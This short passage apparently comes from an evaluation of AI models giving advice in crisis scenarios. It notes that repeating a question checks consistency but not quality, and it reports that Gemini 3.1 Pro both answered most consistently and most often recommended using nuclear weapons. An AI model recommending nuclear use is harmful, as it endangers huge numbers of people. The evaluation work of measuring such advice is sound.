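Repeating the question is a quick way to check whether advice is consistent, even in a crisis, but it can't show whether the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.
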